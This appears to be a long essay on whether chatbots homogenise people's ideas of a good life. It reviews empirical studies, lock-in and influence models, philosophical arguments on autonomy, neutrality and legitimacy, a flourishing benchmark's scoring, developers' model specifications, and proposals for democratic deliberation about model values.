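Some evidence suggests that models affect how people write. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, which reports that AI suggestions make writing more alike, push it towards Western styles and diminish cultural nuances. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Jakesch and colleagues showing that writing with a model can influence people's opinions. Brandstetter and Bartneck reported in 2017 that machines can also influence the words people choose when they speak.

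People can adopt a phrase without adopting the value behind it. Someone might write "investing in myself" on a job application and never think of her life that way. It would be stronger evidence that people had adopted the value if they picked up the phrase from a chatbot and later used it, without being asked, to judge someone else's life.

### Everyday practice

People also learn what a good life contains from what they do every day, and chatbots can change those activities without discussing values. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, a random half for fourteen days and the rest for one. A browser extension blocked 36 websites and checked for messages sent from participants' ChatGPT accounts on any device. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical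 tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

Compared with the one-day group, people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 of a standard deviation, a small effect equivalent to moving someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also saw more people in person and reported more social support, with no detectable change in time spent working. In written answers, 7.7% said they had turned to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as by asking relatives for recipes. About 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

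The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the trial, at 0.16 of a standard deviation. This may be partly because people in the two-week group were, by their own account, still using AI less. The benefit was larger for people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it. That fits the idea that a chatbot gradually replaces the habit of asking other people, but does not prove it.

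These results call for caution, partly because participants knew whether they were giving up AI for a day or two weeks. They had also all agreed to do so for $40 a week, so they may not be typical users. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), although the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. Giving up AI had no significant effect on participants' emotional state or wider psychological well-being. Zhao and colleagues did not measure values, so the trial cannot show whether anyone came to rank friendship differently.

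The trial still matters for the argument because a chatbot with no leaning could have the same effect. Even if it praised friendship in every reply, it might still leave people with fewer reasons to call their friends.

New habits could then change expectations. If people rarely ask each other for small favours, asking may start to feel like an imposition, and people may come to expect less of a good friend. *Tailored to you* offers tentative evidence of such a shift. In its five-day experiment, two of the three groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice.

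Assistants that act for their users could take this further. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) imagine AI that chooses a person's meal, clothes and even partner. They worry that such systems anticipate, or "intercept", things people would otherwise initiate themselves. Suppose an assistant remembers the birthday of the accountant's partner, chooses a present and writes the card. He gets a good present, but the accountant has hardly had to think about him. Whether this would make her care less is an open question, and Schiller and colleagues offer a way to think about it but no evidence.

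### Institutions and their measures

Institutions could spread a model's picture of the good life even to people who never use a chatbot. For example, a city council might use a model to estimate how satisfied its residents are, instead of surveying them. If the model gives too much weight to education and too little to feeling free, as the models in the life-satisfaction studies tended to, the council might pay for more evening courses and neglect policies that give people more control over their time. Charities that wanted council funding would start describing their work in terms of qualifications. After some years, residents might well see qualifications as a mark of a successful life, because the institutions around them rewarded people for having them.

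This would be value capture in Nguyen's original sense, since the council would present people with an explicit and standardised measure. The example is hypothetical, and institutions might use models carefully or not at all. Errors here could affect more people at once than errors through the other routes, but they would be easier to correct. The council could survey a sample of residents and compare their answers with the model's estimates.

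### Models that learn from the people they influence

Companies train new models partly on recent text and on users' reactions, so people's changed views can influence the next model. Feedback can also happen through text alone. When developers repeatedly train models on text that other models wrote, the models lose information about the variety in the original human writing, a problem known as model collapse. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) focuses more on feedback that works by changing people's views. After months of talking to a chatbot, the accountant might write a blog post about why careers should come first. She would have written every word herself, so a filter for AI-written text would let the post through, and the next model could learn from it.

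Qiu and colleagues call the possible result "lock-in", where some ideas become dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or vanish. In their mathematical model, many people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes her own observations and consults the same AI, which learns from everyone's opinions. Lock-in arises in the model because users count their own opinions twice. A user tells the AI her opinion, the AI combines it with other people's, and she treats the answer as independent evidence even though it contains her own opinion. She becomes more confident, and the AI learns from her new confidence.

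Let *N* − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each user's opinion, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's opinion as just as trustworthy as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if

(*N* − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

The product measures how much borrowed confidence grows or shrinks on each trip round the loop. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, so borrowed confidence fades and people's own observations eventually lead them to the truth. With both weights at 0.2, it is 4, and borrowed confidence grows faster than the evidence can correct it. Millions of users don't guarantee lock-in, because people and models may give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

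The result applies only loosely to ideas of the good life. The mathematics assumes that there is a correct answer and that everyone keeps receiving evidence about it, but there may be no correct answer to how much a career should matter. Double counting could still make people too confident in a ranking that they had partly taught the AI.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1 Nano played both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit debate forum and included whether population decline would be good for future young people. On every topic, the simulated people converged near one extreme. On one, their average position moved from about the middle of the scale to around 0.9, where 1 was the most extreme view. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and language models may be more easily persuaded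 than humans.

Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, which covers a year of conversations by about 167,000 people. The researchers arranged the concepts in users' messages into a tree, and counted messages as more diverse when their concepts lay on more distant branches. Among concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a fall after updates, but only two falls were statistically significant.

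This is suggestive, but Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why diversity dropped, and they call for randomised experiments. A narrower range of topics also needn't mean a narrower range of values. People may have learned which questions a chatbot answers well, and two users who both ask about divorce may disagree about it completely.

### Whether small effects add up

An example with invented numbers shows how a tiny influence could either transform a society or hardly affect it. Suppose three people rate, from 0 to 10, how much weight they give to achievement relative to love. They start at 2, 5 and 8.

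A chatbot might push everyone equally. If it adds 0.4 to each person's position, the average rises from 5 to 5.4, but the differences between people stay the same. Alternatively, it might pull people towards its own position, *m*. In each round of conversations, a person moves a fraction *a* of the way from her current position *x* towards *m*. Her friends, habits and memories also bring her a fraction *b* of the way back towards her starting point, *x*₀. Her next position is

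*x* + *a*(*m* − *x*) + *b*(*x*₀ − *x*)

She stops moving when the two forces balance, which happens at

(*a*·*m* + *b*·*x*₀) / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.18, this is 0.1*m* + 0.9*x*₀, so she ends up a tenth of the way to the chatbot's position, however many conversations she has. The table shows where the three people end up if *m* = 9.

| Influence | Final positions | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
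|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 5, 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Equal push of 0.4 | 2.4, 5.4, 8.4 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Pull, with *b* = 0.18 | 2.7, 5.4, 8.1 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Pull, with *b* = 0.02 | 5.5, 7, 8.5 | 7 | 3 |
| Pull, with *b* = 0 | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 0 |

The last three rows have the same weak pull from the chatbot and differ only in how strongly people return to their old values, so it matters a lot whether effects last. With no return and one round of conversations a week, people cover half the distance to the chatbot's position in about 34 weeks. Persistence also matters for a push of size *c* in every round. If people return as before, they settle *c*/*b* above where they started, but without any return they keep moving.

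The table also shows why researchers should measure variety as well as averages. The equal push and the first pull produce the same average, but only the pull makes people more alike. The shift that Rahman and colleagues observed looks more like a push, and it had mostly faded by the next task. This fading suggests a strong return after one conversation, but the return may be weaker after hundreds.

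The illustration also assumes that people's starting points stay fixed. In practice, the accountant's friends and family help bring her back to her old values, and they may use chatbots too. Suppose each person returns towards the group's current average instead of their own starting point. People above the average then move down and people below it move up, and these movements cancel out. Only the chatbot's pull still changes the average, which eventually reaches *m* however weak that pull is. An experiment on one person whose friends don't use chatbots could therefore badly underestimate what would happen if everyone did.

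### Reasons to expect less change

Real people also get ideas about how to live from schools, employers, advertising, films and religions, which often disagree with one another. A teenager may hear about ambition from a chatbot and about duty from her grandmother, and her grandmother may well influence her more. Television brought the same messages to millions of people before chatbots did. Chatbots are unusual in applying their ideas to the user's own situation, but that alone does not show that they have more influence than a school.

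Models also differ, and researchers disagree about how much. *The One-Word Census* (2026) examines how much the answers chosen by 105 language models overlap. It cites both *Artificial Hivemind*, which argues that models' open-ended answers are strikingly alike, and a later paper that re-evaluates the evidence for that claim. Models could also grow further apart, and the title of *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) gives one possible cause. If conservatives and progressives choose different chatbots and each company trains on its own users' reactions, the chatbots may come to resemble their users.

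That would prevent everyone from converging on one ideal, but each group could still become more uniform. Qiu and colleagues similarly think personalised models would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Whether variety falls overall will depend on several factors listed in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, including how few companies provide the models, how similar their outputs are, how varied users' questions are, and how often people act on the advice.

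Users can also resist by ignoring advice, mocking a chatbot's stock phrases or valuing human company more because machines are so common. Taylor, whom Monti quotes, thought people are never fully dominated by their language because they constantly reshape it. But users have to notice an influence to resist it, which is hard when the influence lies in how much space each consideration gets, such as four paragraphs for one and a sentence for another.

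The most hopeful objection is that chatbots may widen people's ideas of how they could live. Someone in a small town might learn about careers, religions or kinds of family that nobody around her has mentioned. This could make people's ideas of the good life more varied even if the model leaned towards some of them, provided people were free to reject those.

But new options can also create new expectations. Before mobile phones, nobody had to explain why they were unreachable on a walk, whereas now people often do. Similarly, if a chatbot can quickly plan a move to any city, the accountant may be less free than her parents were to stay in Leeds and live an ordinary life without having to justify it.

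### What long-term evidence exists

The available evidence covers short periods. Zhao and colleagues followed people for five weeks, and the WildChat conversations span a year. By comparison, American opinion on premarital sex took about four decades to move from 29% to 55%. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that language model researchers should shift their focus from short-term tests of what models write to measuring how people change over long periods. They note that some effects might not appear at all in a brief interaction.

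Randomised studies would have to run for years to show a lasting change in individuals. Zhao and colleagues point out that it is getting harder to give a random group access to AI, because fewer people have never used it. Researchers could ask existing users to stop, but few would agree to do so for years. Companies could instead randomly vary how their chatbots discuss work and relationships, with users' consent, and track the effects.

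Even a good study of individuals could miss a change in a society's shared idea of the good life. If chatbots changed the words and expectations of everyone in Leeds, including people who never used them, comparing users with non-users might show no difference. Researchers would have to compare whole communities that adopted chatbots at different times or to different degrees, as Goldin and Katz compared states. They would also need evidence beyond value questionnaires, such as what people call a woman who turns down a promotion and whether her firm ever offers her another.

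## Whether a model may favour one way of living

People often change one another's values without wronging anyone. A piano teacher does it, and so does a friend who keeps saying how happy she has been since she left London. So even if chatbots lean towards growth and achievement, and their users come to share that leaning, critics still have to explain what is wrong with it. They can appeal to autonomy, neutrality or legitimacy. How well each argument works depends largely on who is asking for advice, so it helps to consider three people besides the accountant.

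- A novice nun is eight months from her first vows. She misses her old work as a nurse and asks whether her doubts mean she should leave.
- A founder works 90 hours a week on his company and asks for a timetable that would free up five more.
- A daughter has turned down two jobs to care for her father, who has dementia. She asks whether she is wasting her life.

A model that favoured growth over personal ties might encourage a nun to consider life outside the convent, write a timetable for a company founder, and send a list of care homes to a daughter looking after her parent. Any of these could be a good response, since the nun may be miserable and the daughter exhausted. People disagree about whether a model should be allowed to start out preferring some ways of living to others.

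### The argument from autonomy

1. People should reach their values through their own reflection.
2. A leaning in a chatbot's replies changes people's values without engaging their reflection.
3. So developers should not give people a chatbot that leans.

One objection is that nobody reaches values alone. The nun grew up in a devout family, and the founder got his ideas from other founders. Philosophers such as Gerald Dworkin reply that autonomy depends less on where a desire came from than on whether the person can examine it and accept or change it. On this view, the nun can be autonomous even as she promises obedience, if she has thought about the promise and wants to make it.

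Another objection is that autonomy is only one contested ideal among others. The nun's order prizes obedience, and a chatbot that told her to trust her own path would be taking sides against it. Defenders of autonomy can reply that being able to examine one's way of life, and to leave it, is different from the ideal of continually designing one's own life. A chatbot can protect that ability without recommending the ideal. This is difficult, because even a question like "what do you want?" suits the founder better than the nun, who may be trying to work out what God wants.

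The claim that a model's leaning fails to engage people's reflection is doubtful when the chatbot argues openly, because if it tells the founder why he should sleep more, he can disagree. Emphasis is harder to examine, because a reader can't easily weigh what the model left out. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* lists selective emphasis as a way to create a false impression, along with misleading statements that are technically true. People's priorities also shifted in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, even though the researchers had told the models to recommend nothing. But that shift soon faded, and it may not have come from the models' leanings.

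Anthropic usefully suggests testing for manipulation by asking whether the person would be upset to learn how someone was influencing her. The founder might read that his chatbot favours ambition and say that this is why he likes it. The daughter would probably mind learning that hers gives little weight to family ties, whoever is asking. The argument from autonomy therefore counts mainly against hidden leanings. Disclosure would only partly answer it, because the daughter could know about the leaning and still not know what a reply without it would have contained.

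### The argument from neutrality

1. Those with great power over others should not favour one conception of the good life.
2. The companies behind the most popular chatbots have great power over others.
3. So these companies should not let their models favour one.

Neutrality can mean at least three things here, and an adviser can achieve some of them but not others.

Neutrality of effect would mean leaving every way of life as common as it would otherwise have been, which no adviser can do. Even an accurate account of respite care may lead the daughter to take a job. Rawls thought this neutrality impracticable even for a state, because any just institutions will help some ways of life spread while others decline. Saying nothing also has effects. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes OpenAI's specification for its models as stating that "refusing to discuss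 a topic is itself a form of agenda".

Neutrality of aim requires only that the adviser does not set out to promote a particular way of life. Developers can meet this standard, but it is too lax, because a developer with neutral aims can still produce a badly lopsided model. The three models in Chen and colleagues' study ranked connection last, but nobody has shown that any company wanted this.

Neutrality of justification requires that the adviser's reasons not assume that one conception of the good is better than another. A state has to find reasons that citizens of every outlook could accept, but an adviser is talking to one person and can use that person's own outlook. For example, a chatbot can remind the founder that he hoped to have children by forty without judging whether children matter more than companies.

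This is the most useful of the three for an adviser, but it fails when someone doubts their own outlook. The nun cannot decide whether to take vows by consulting the commitments she is unsure about. A chatbot could describe each life as it looks to people who love it, and suggest she talk to some of them. The layout of the reply also matters, because a table of pros and cons presents a vocation rather like a consumer purchase.

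A more modest standard is that a model should help people equally well whichever life they plan to live. Researchers could test this by writing pairs of messages, one from a novice who has decided to stay and one from a novice who has decided to leave, and comparing how thorough and encouraging the replies are. A model could pass this test even if its advice influenced which lives people chose.

### Whether a duty of states applies to firms

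The philosophers who defended neutrality were writing about governments. Ronald Dworkin argued that a government must treat its citizens as equals, and that it fails to do so if it prefers one conception of the good life to another. Charles Larmore based neutrality on respect for persons, which requires that people subject to force can see the justification for it. Rawls also stressed that political power is coercive, and left churches, universities and clubs free to promote their own ideals.

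These reasons do not easily apply to a company. OpenAI cannot fine the founder for taking a holiday, and he can stop using ChatGPT whenever he likes. A Catholic publisher could release a chatbot that praised religious vocations without wronging anyone, as long as the publisher was open about this.

But Rawls had another reason for holding a society's main institutions, such as the constitution, the economy and the family, to special standards. He thought their effects on people's lives were profound and present from the start. If most people consulted chatbots about personal decisions from childhood on, chatbots could have similar effects, even without coercion. The freedom to switch is also worth less if the alternatives lean the same way, as the models in Chen and colleagues' study did.

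The original argument applies directly when a state dictates a model's values. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese law requires generative AI to align with core socialist values. A company that followed such a rule would pass on a government's view of how to live.

Elsewhere, the claim that AI companies have great power over people's values is still partly a prediction, since the effects found in experiments are mostly small or short-lived. This supports a weaker duty of neutrality for companies than for states. A company that presents its chatbot as an impartial adviser for everyone should try to make it impartial, and should try harder as people come to rely on it. A company may sell a partisan adviser as long as it is honest with users about the partisanship.

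### The argument from legitimacy

1. Anyone who shapes how very many people live should have their authorisation, or at least answer to them.
2. AI companies shape how very many people live, and nobody authorised them to do it.
3. So their influence is illegitimate, even when the advice is good.

This argument would still apply if a company discovered exactly the right balance between work and love and trained its model on it, just as a stranger would have no right to rearrange the daughter's furniture even if the result were beautiful.

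Novelists, magazine editors and preachers also shape how people live without being elected, but there are many of them, they disagree, and their audiences usually know whose opinion they are getting. Anthropic offers a better way to judge such influence, in guidance meant mainly for matters such as coups and rigged elections. Anthropic has Claude judge whether someone's power is legitimate by asking whether they gained it through a fair process, whether anything holds them to account and whether they act openly.

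These questions give mixed results when applied to Anthropic's own influence over how people live. The company counts building better products as a fair way to gain power. It also publishes its constitution, which, as it points out, lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours it intended, but a leaning that nobody intended would not appear there. Accountability is the weakest point, since a daughter who dislikes how Claude weighs care against work can do little except complain or cancel.

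Laukkonen and colleagues describe this as a democratic deficit, in which a handful of scientists largely decide the values of the leading models. Several of the paper's writers work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, though they were giving their own views. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that it wants AI that more people can understand and help shape. That accepts part of the complaint, but helping to shape a model gives people much less power than being able to overrule its maker.

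A company could reply that users authorise its influence by choosing its product. This reply has some force for the founder, who tried four chatbots and kept the one he liked. But most people choose a chatbot for its price or its help with spreadsheets, without seeing how it ranks love and work. The daughter's father did not choose the chatbot at all, yet he may move into a home partly because of what it told her. So having good values does not give a company the right to spread them. Whether citizens would do better than companies is a separate question.

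### The case for taking a side

Perfectionists hold that some ways of living really are better than others, and that institutions may promote the better ones. Joseph Raz set out the best-known modern version in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that people want lives that are actually good, not just lives they believe are good. He considered autonomy essential to a good life in modern societies, but valuable only when people use it for worthwhile things. Autonomy also requires a range of worthwhile options, many of which exist only because a society keeps them going. For example, nobody can become a nun without a religious order to join. Raz concluded that governments should support good ways of life, mostly by means other than force.

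Raz also believed that there are many good lives, that living one rules out others, and that they often can't be ranked on a common scale. So his view does not support a model that ranks the founder above the nun. It would allow a model to treat all three lives as worthwhile and still advise against gambling away one's savings. It even gives a reason to worry about a leaning towards growth, because if steady encouragement to move on emptied the convents and left fewer people willing to care for their parents, everyone would have fewer good lives to choose from.

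The usual objection to perfectionism is that someone has to decide which lives are worthwhile, and may get it wrong. A model could repeat the same mistake in millions of conversations. Models have already misjudged what makes people satisfied with their lives, which is some reason for caution. A perfectionist could reply that a model needs to be confident only about extreme cases, such as addiction or cruelty. That seems right, but it makes perfectionism much less ambitious, and a model that followed it would have little advice for any of the three users.

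Another argument for taking a side is that an adviser with no view of well-being is a bad adviser. Suppose the founder mentions in passing that he has been having chest pains. An adviser with no idea of what is good for him would have no reason to single out the pains, and would just find him the five hours. Laukkonen and colleagues compare a good AI adviser to a doctor, who promotes a patient's health as well as following instructions, but leaves the final choice to the patient.

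A cardiologist can tell the founder that the pains are dangerous, but has no special knowledge of whether his company is worth the risk. Raz thought people should usually follow an authority when doing so helps them act on the reasons that already apply to them, unless it is more important that they decide for themselves. That is a reason to defer to a doctor about the dose of a heart drug, but not to defer to others about whether to take vows, because part of the value of a vow is that the nun has made the decision herself.

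A model therefore needs some view of well-being, at least enough to notice what matters to nearly everyone, such as health and having people to rely on. For most purposes, it does not need to rank these things. The daughter's question is difficult because her father's care and her own career compete for the same hours, and an adviser cannot avoid weighting them. The model can start from the weights she gives them, tell her when it is adding its own, and change them when she objects.

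### Guidance by consent

Laukkonen and colleagues argue that most work on aligning AI with human aims tries only to prevent harm, so a system could pass every safety test and still flatter its users or waste their time. They call for "positive alignment", meaning AI that is safe and also supports human and ecological flourishing, in ways that users help define and many different bodies oversee. They decline to choose between rival theories of well-being.

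They answer the charge of paternalism by distinguishing guidance a user has consented to from goals that someone else has set. The founder could ask a chatbot to object whenever he plans to work past midnight, and it would then hold him to his own wishes. They also imagine a market in which communities add their own values to a general-purpose model. For example, a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity.

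Consent works well for the founder, who knows what he wants help with, but it is less reassuring for the nun. If she agreed on her first day to use a chatbot commissioned by her order, that agreement would not justify the chatbot talking her out of her doubts ten months later. Most people would probably never choose a package, so any leaning in the general model would still reach them. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when an AI may, for the sake of a user's long-term good, resist what she says she wants. They also accept that any attempt at alignment starts from some culture's point of view, and that many people will find the result less than ideal or even harmful.

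Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a narrower proposal. They want every provider to offer at least one widely available mode that it trains and tests for long-term well-being. They define this as how far a conversation supports someone's functioning and life over time, rather than how far it improves their mood. Users would have to switch this mode on, and the ordinary mode would stay as it is. Providers could ask volunteers days or weeks after a conversation how things had turned out, and might eventually use the results in training.

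Users would also choose what role the model plays. This is how each role might work for the three users:

| Role | Novice nun | Founder | Daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concierge: does what the user asks | Drafts a letter to her superior | Finds the five hours | Lists jobs that fit around her father's care |
| Collaborator: thinks with the user | Helps her tell doubt from tiredness | Looks for work he could hand over | Compares ways of sharing the care |
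| Coach: challenges the user | Asks what she would miss if she left | Points out that he has cancelled on his sister three times | Asks why her brother does none of it |

The coach has to decide which way to push, and it could just as well ask the nun what she would miss if she stayed. Anderson and colleagues want the coach to connect each challenge to the user's stated goals or to evidence, briefly explain its reasoning and let the user overrule it. They concede this does not remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and screen design also steer people, and they want auditors to check these too.

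Less obviously, the outcomes they propose to measure favour some ways of living over others. Progress towards goals is much easier to record for a founder with a sales target than for a nun who is trying to want less. They also suggest measuring whether people feel less regret, but a model can reduce regret by changing what someone values. If conversations led the daughter to put her career first, she might not regret the care home. The search for value judgment distortion in Claude's conversations had a similar limitation. Providers could partly avoid the problem by recording users' priorities at the start and judging the outcomes against both these and their later priorities.

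Even so, the proposal improves on training only for immediate approval, which also favours some outcomes but leaves them unstated. Anderson and colleagues would make providers disclose what each mode optimises for. They would also add limits on harm to other people, which matters to the daughter's father.

### Whose idea of flourishing a test contains

A developer that trained a model to support flourishing would need a way to score it, and the score would depend on somebody's idea of flourishing. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, built such a test, the Flourishing AI Benchmark, with 1,229 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. About seven in ten have a fixed correct answer. The rest are open questions, such as what to do when one feels lost on a spiritual path, and language models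 acting as experts grade the replies. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 28 models tested, with 72 out of 100, short of the 90 that the researchers chose as a sign of strong alignment. All 28 models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the scoring method.

Six of the areas come from Tyler VanderWeele at Harvard, who looked for goods that nearly everyone wants. He counted religious community as a path to flourishing but not as one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a seventh area, partly because of findings by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, directed the research, and staff of Biblica, a Bible publisher, contributed.

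Adding faith changes the results considerably. The overall score is a geometric mean, which means multiplying the seven scores together and taking the seventh root, so one low score pulls the total down sharply. For o3, whose score for faith was 43, this gives

(87 × 79 × 43 × 88 × 68 × 66 × 83)^(1/7) ≈ 72

Without faith, the geometric mean of the other six scores is about 78. A secular critic might call it biased to include faith, which lowers the score, but leaving faith out would also be a choice. The nun would think it absurd to measure her flourishing without mentioning God.

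The rubric for open questions is harder to defend, because it rewards persuasion. Graders answer 25 yes-or-no questions about each reply, and each answer adds or subtracts points. A reply earns one point for strongly encouraging decisions in line with the area in question, one for exhorting the reader in line with clear values and a broader narrative, and a quarter of a point for being persuasive. The published weights allow at most 30.25 points, which the researchers divide by 32.5 to get a percentage. A reply that earned every point except those for persuasion would score 28 / 32.5, or about 86%, which is below the 90% that counts as strong alignment. A chatbot that gave the nun a careful, even-handed answer about her vows would lose marks for its restraint, although the rubric also gives a point each for admitting uncertainty and respecting diverse values.

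The benchmark can also miss what a reply leaves out. Graders score a reply on another area of life only if they judge the reply relevant to that area. A timetable for the founder that never mentioned his friends or his sister might therefore lose no marks on relationships. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which matters a great deal if models' leanings show mainly in what they emphasise.

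The benchmark's creators also accept that it may favour Western ideas of well-being. Some of its questions on character ask what is wrong by "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". The benchmark grades replies without measuring their effect on users' lives, so a high score shows that the replies fit a particular idea of flourishing, but not whether they help users flourish.

### What developers say they want

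Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or imposing its own notion of what is good for different people. To do this, Claude is supposed to draw on what people have long recognised as good and bad influences. The company considers flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation corrosive, and moralising disrespectful. It sees honesty, encouraging real connection and supporting a person's growth as signs of care. It accepts users relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection.

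The founder's case is fairly straightforward under this guidance. Anthropic says that when someone takes on a risky personal venture, Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs. So Claude should raise the chest pains and his lack of sleep, then help with the timetable if he still wants it.

The nun's case needs more judgement, because an enclosed convent could look like isolation and "supporting growth" could sound like a reason for her to leave. Claude would have to recognise that a woman who withdraws from the world to pray is in a very different position from one whose partner has cut her off from her friends. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and a rule against isolation would serve the nun badly.

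The guidance lists both connection and growth, the two goods the daughter is torn between, without ranking them. Not ranking them is reasonable, but any leaning Claude picked up in training could then shape its reply. Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine a thousand people sending the same message and treat its reply as a policy for all of them. Some of these carers would be close to collapse, and others would want to hear that what they are doing is worthwhile. A good policy would be to find out which kind of carer the daughter is before mentioning care homes.

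Anthropic warns that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society, and it wants to avoid making people's views more alike. It also admits that its intentions for Claude's ethics are not fully neutral, and aims for value judgements that a wide range of people can be reasonably comfortable with. However, its detailed guidance on even-handedness is about political and social topics. For example, Claude should give a balanced account of the arguments about abortion and usually keep its own opinion to itself. A choice between pursuing a career and caring for a sick parent is not a political controversy, so Claude could easily favour one option without anyone noticing.

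OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar gap. When OpenAI published a new version in February 2025, it said its models should understand users' goals, help them make their own best decisions, give critical feedback when appropriate and avoid steering them with an agenda. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, an update in December 2025 added that the models should love humanity and be curious and warm. A ban on agendas is closest to neutrality of aim, but a model can favour careers over family even if nobody had an agenda.

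Either company could make its commitment more demanding by stating how a model should divide its attention when two things a user cares about conflict. It could then test the model with pairs of users who differ only in what they want, such as a daughter who wants to keep caring for her father and another who wants to stop, and publish how well the model helped each.

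## Why and how far citizens should deliberate about a model's values

A company that published all those results would still have decided by itself how much a career should count against caring for a sick parent. It could instead let the people affected deliberate about that question. In democratic deliberation, equals exchange reasons before they decide, instead of merely counting the preferences they started with.

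Deliberation can bring out experiences, changes of mind and new proposals that other ways of consulting people would mostly miss. Suppose a hundred people from across Britain meet to decide whether a chatbot should, by default, raise family duties when someone asks about a career move. On the first morning, seventy like the idea. Then a woman explains that her parents talked her out of a university place by appealing to duty, and a man says his sister took a job abroad and left him to look after their mother alone. By the evening, some people have changed their minds, and several want a different rule from the one they came to discuss.

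| Method | What people do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | Say what they already think | What they would think after hearing the others |
| Market choice | Pick the chatbot they like best | The mother, who is nobody's customer |
| Expert review | Leave the question to specialists | Any say for those who live with the result |
| Rating answers | Mark one reply as better than another | Their reasons, and the general rule |

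Developers already rely heavily on ratings. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, users could approve or disapprove of an answer and suggest a better one. In *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology*, Cooper (2023) objects that such feedback fits replies to individual preferences without letting users discuss with one another what a good reply would be.

People also use "democratising AI" to mean things that involve no deliberation. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of its profits and wider influence over its governance. These aims can conflict, and only the last is about who decides. For example, giving everyone in Leeds a free chatbot would widen its use without giving them a say in how it weighs love and work.

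### What deliberation requires

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. In his "ideal speech situation", everyone has an equal chance to speak and be heard, and people are persuaded only by the better argument. Real discussions fall short of this ideal, partly because institutions use complex language. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a project to help migrants, elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities take part in public debate. The project found that at least 92% of the sentences in a set of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying.

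Joshua Cohen, another philosopher, argued that decisions are legitimate when equals could reach a free and reasoned agreement on them. Participants have to offer reasons the others could accept, and wealth or rank must not give anyone extra influence. They also have to be able to act on their conclusions. If they still disagree after a full discussion, they can vote.

The political scientist James Fishkin turned such ideals into a procedure called deliberative polling. A random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing papers, discusses the issue in moderated groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. Fishkin judges the discussion by whether people had accurate information, heard the main arguments on each side, represented the range of public views, and weighed arguments sincerely on their merits. He also described a trilemma in which mass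 participation, political equality and real deliberation are hard to combine. A referendum offers participation and equality, while an assembly of a hundred people can offer equality and deliberation but leaves out nearly everyone.

For the question about family duties, inclusion would mean inviting partners, parents and carers as well as users. Participants would need to see how the model currently answers such questions, and perhaps only the company knows this in detail. The company would also have to state beforehand what it will do with the result, because otherwise it would only be collecting opinions, as in a focus group.

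### The case for applying it to models

Cooper made an early argument for public deliberation about language models, which one can set out as follows:

1. Language models affect whole societies, including people who never use them.
2. The developers who specify how a model behaves build their own values into it.
3. A small group of developers can neither foresee every risk to such varied people nor speak for them.
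4. Decisions that affect a whole society are democratically legitimate only if the people subject to them can deliberate about them.
5. So users and others affected should deliberate, together with developers, about how models behave and where companies deploy them.

Language models do operate at the scale of whole societies, but that alone does little to show that citizens should deliberate about their values. Cooper calls language models a "societal-scale technology", meaning one that developers build from interactions with society or that affects society once they release it. This definition also covers washing machines, which citizens do not hold assemblies about. The case for deliberation also depends on whether models affect something people have a special interest in controlling, such as their values, and there is still little evidence of lasting effects of that kind.

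The claim about developers' values also needs amending, because a model may lean towards growth without anyone having chosen that. Developers are still responsible if they know about such a leaning and leave it in place. But if an assembly rewrote a company's specification, the trained model might hardly change.

Most of the dispute is about legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about values and about whether questions of value have correct answers. If a company could prove that its weighting of love and work was right, the proof would justify the weighting. Since it cannot, the weighting needs another justification, which advocates of democratic alignment hope to provide by giving everyone affected a say.

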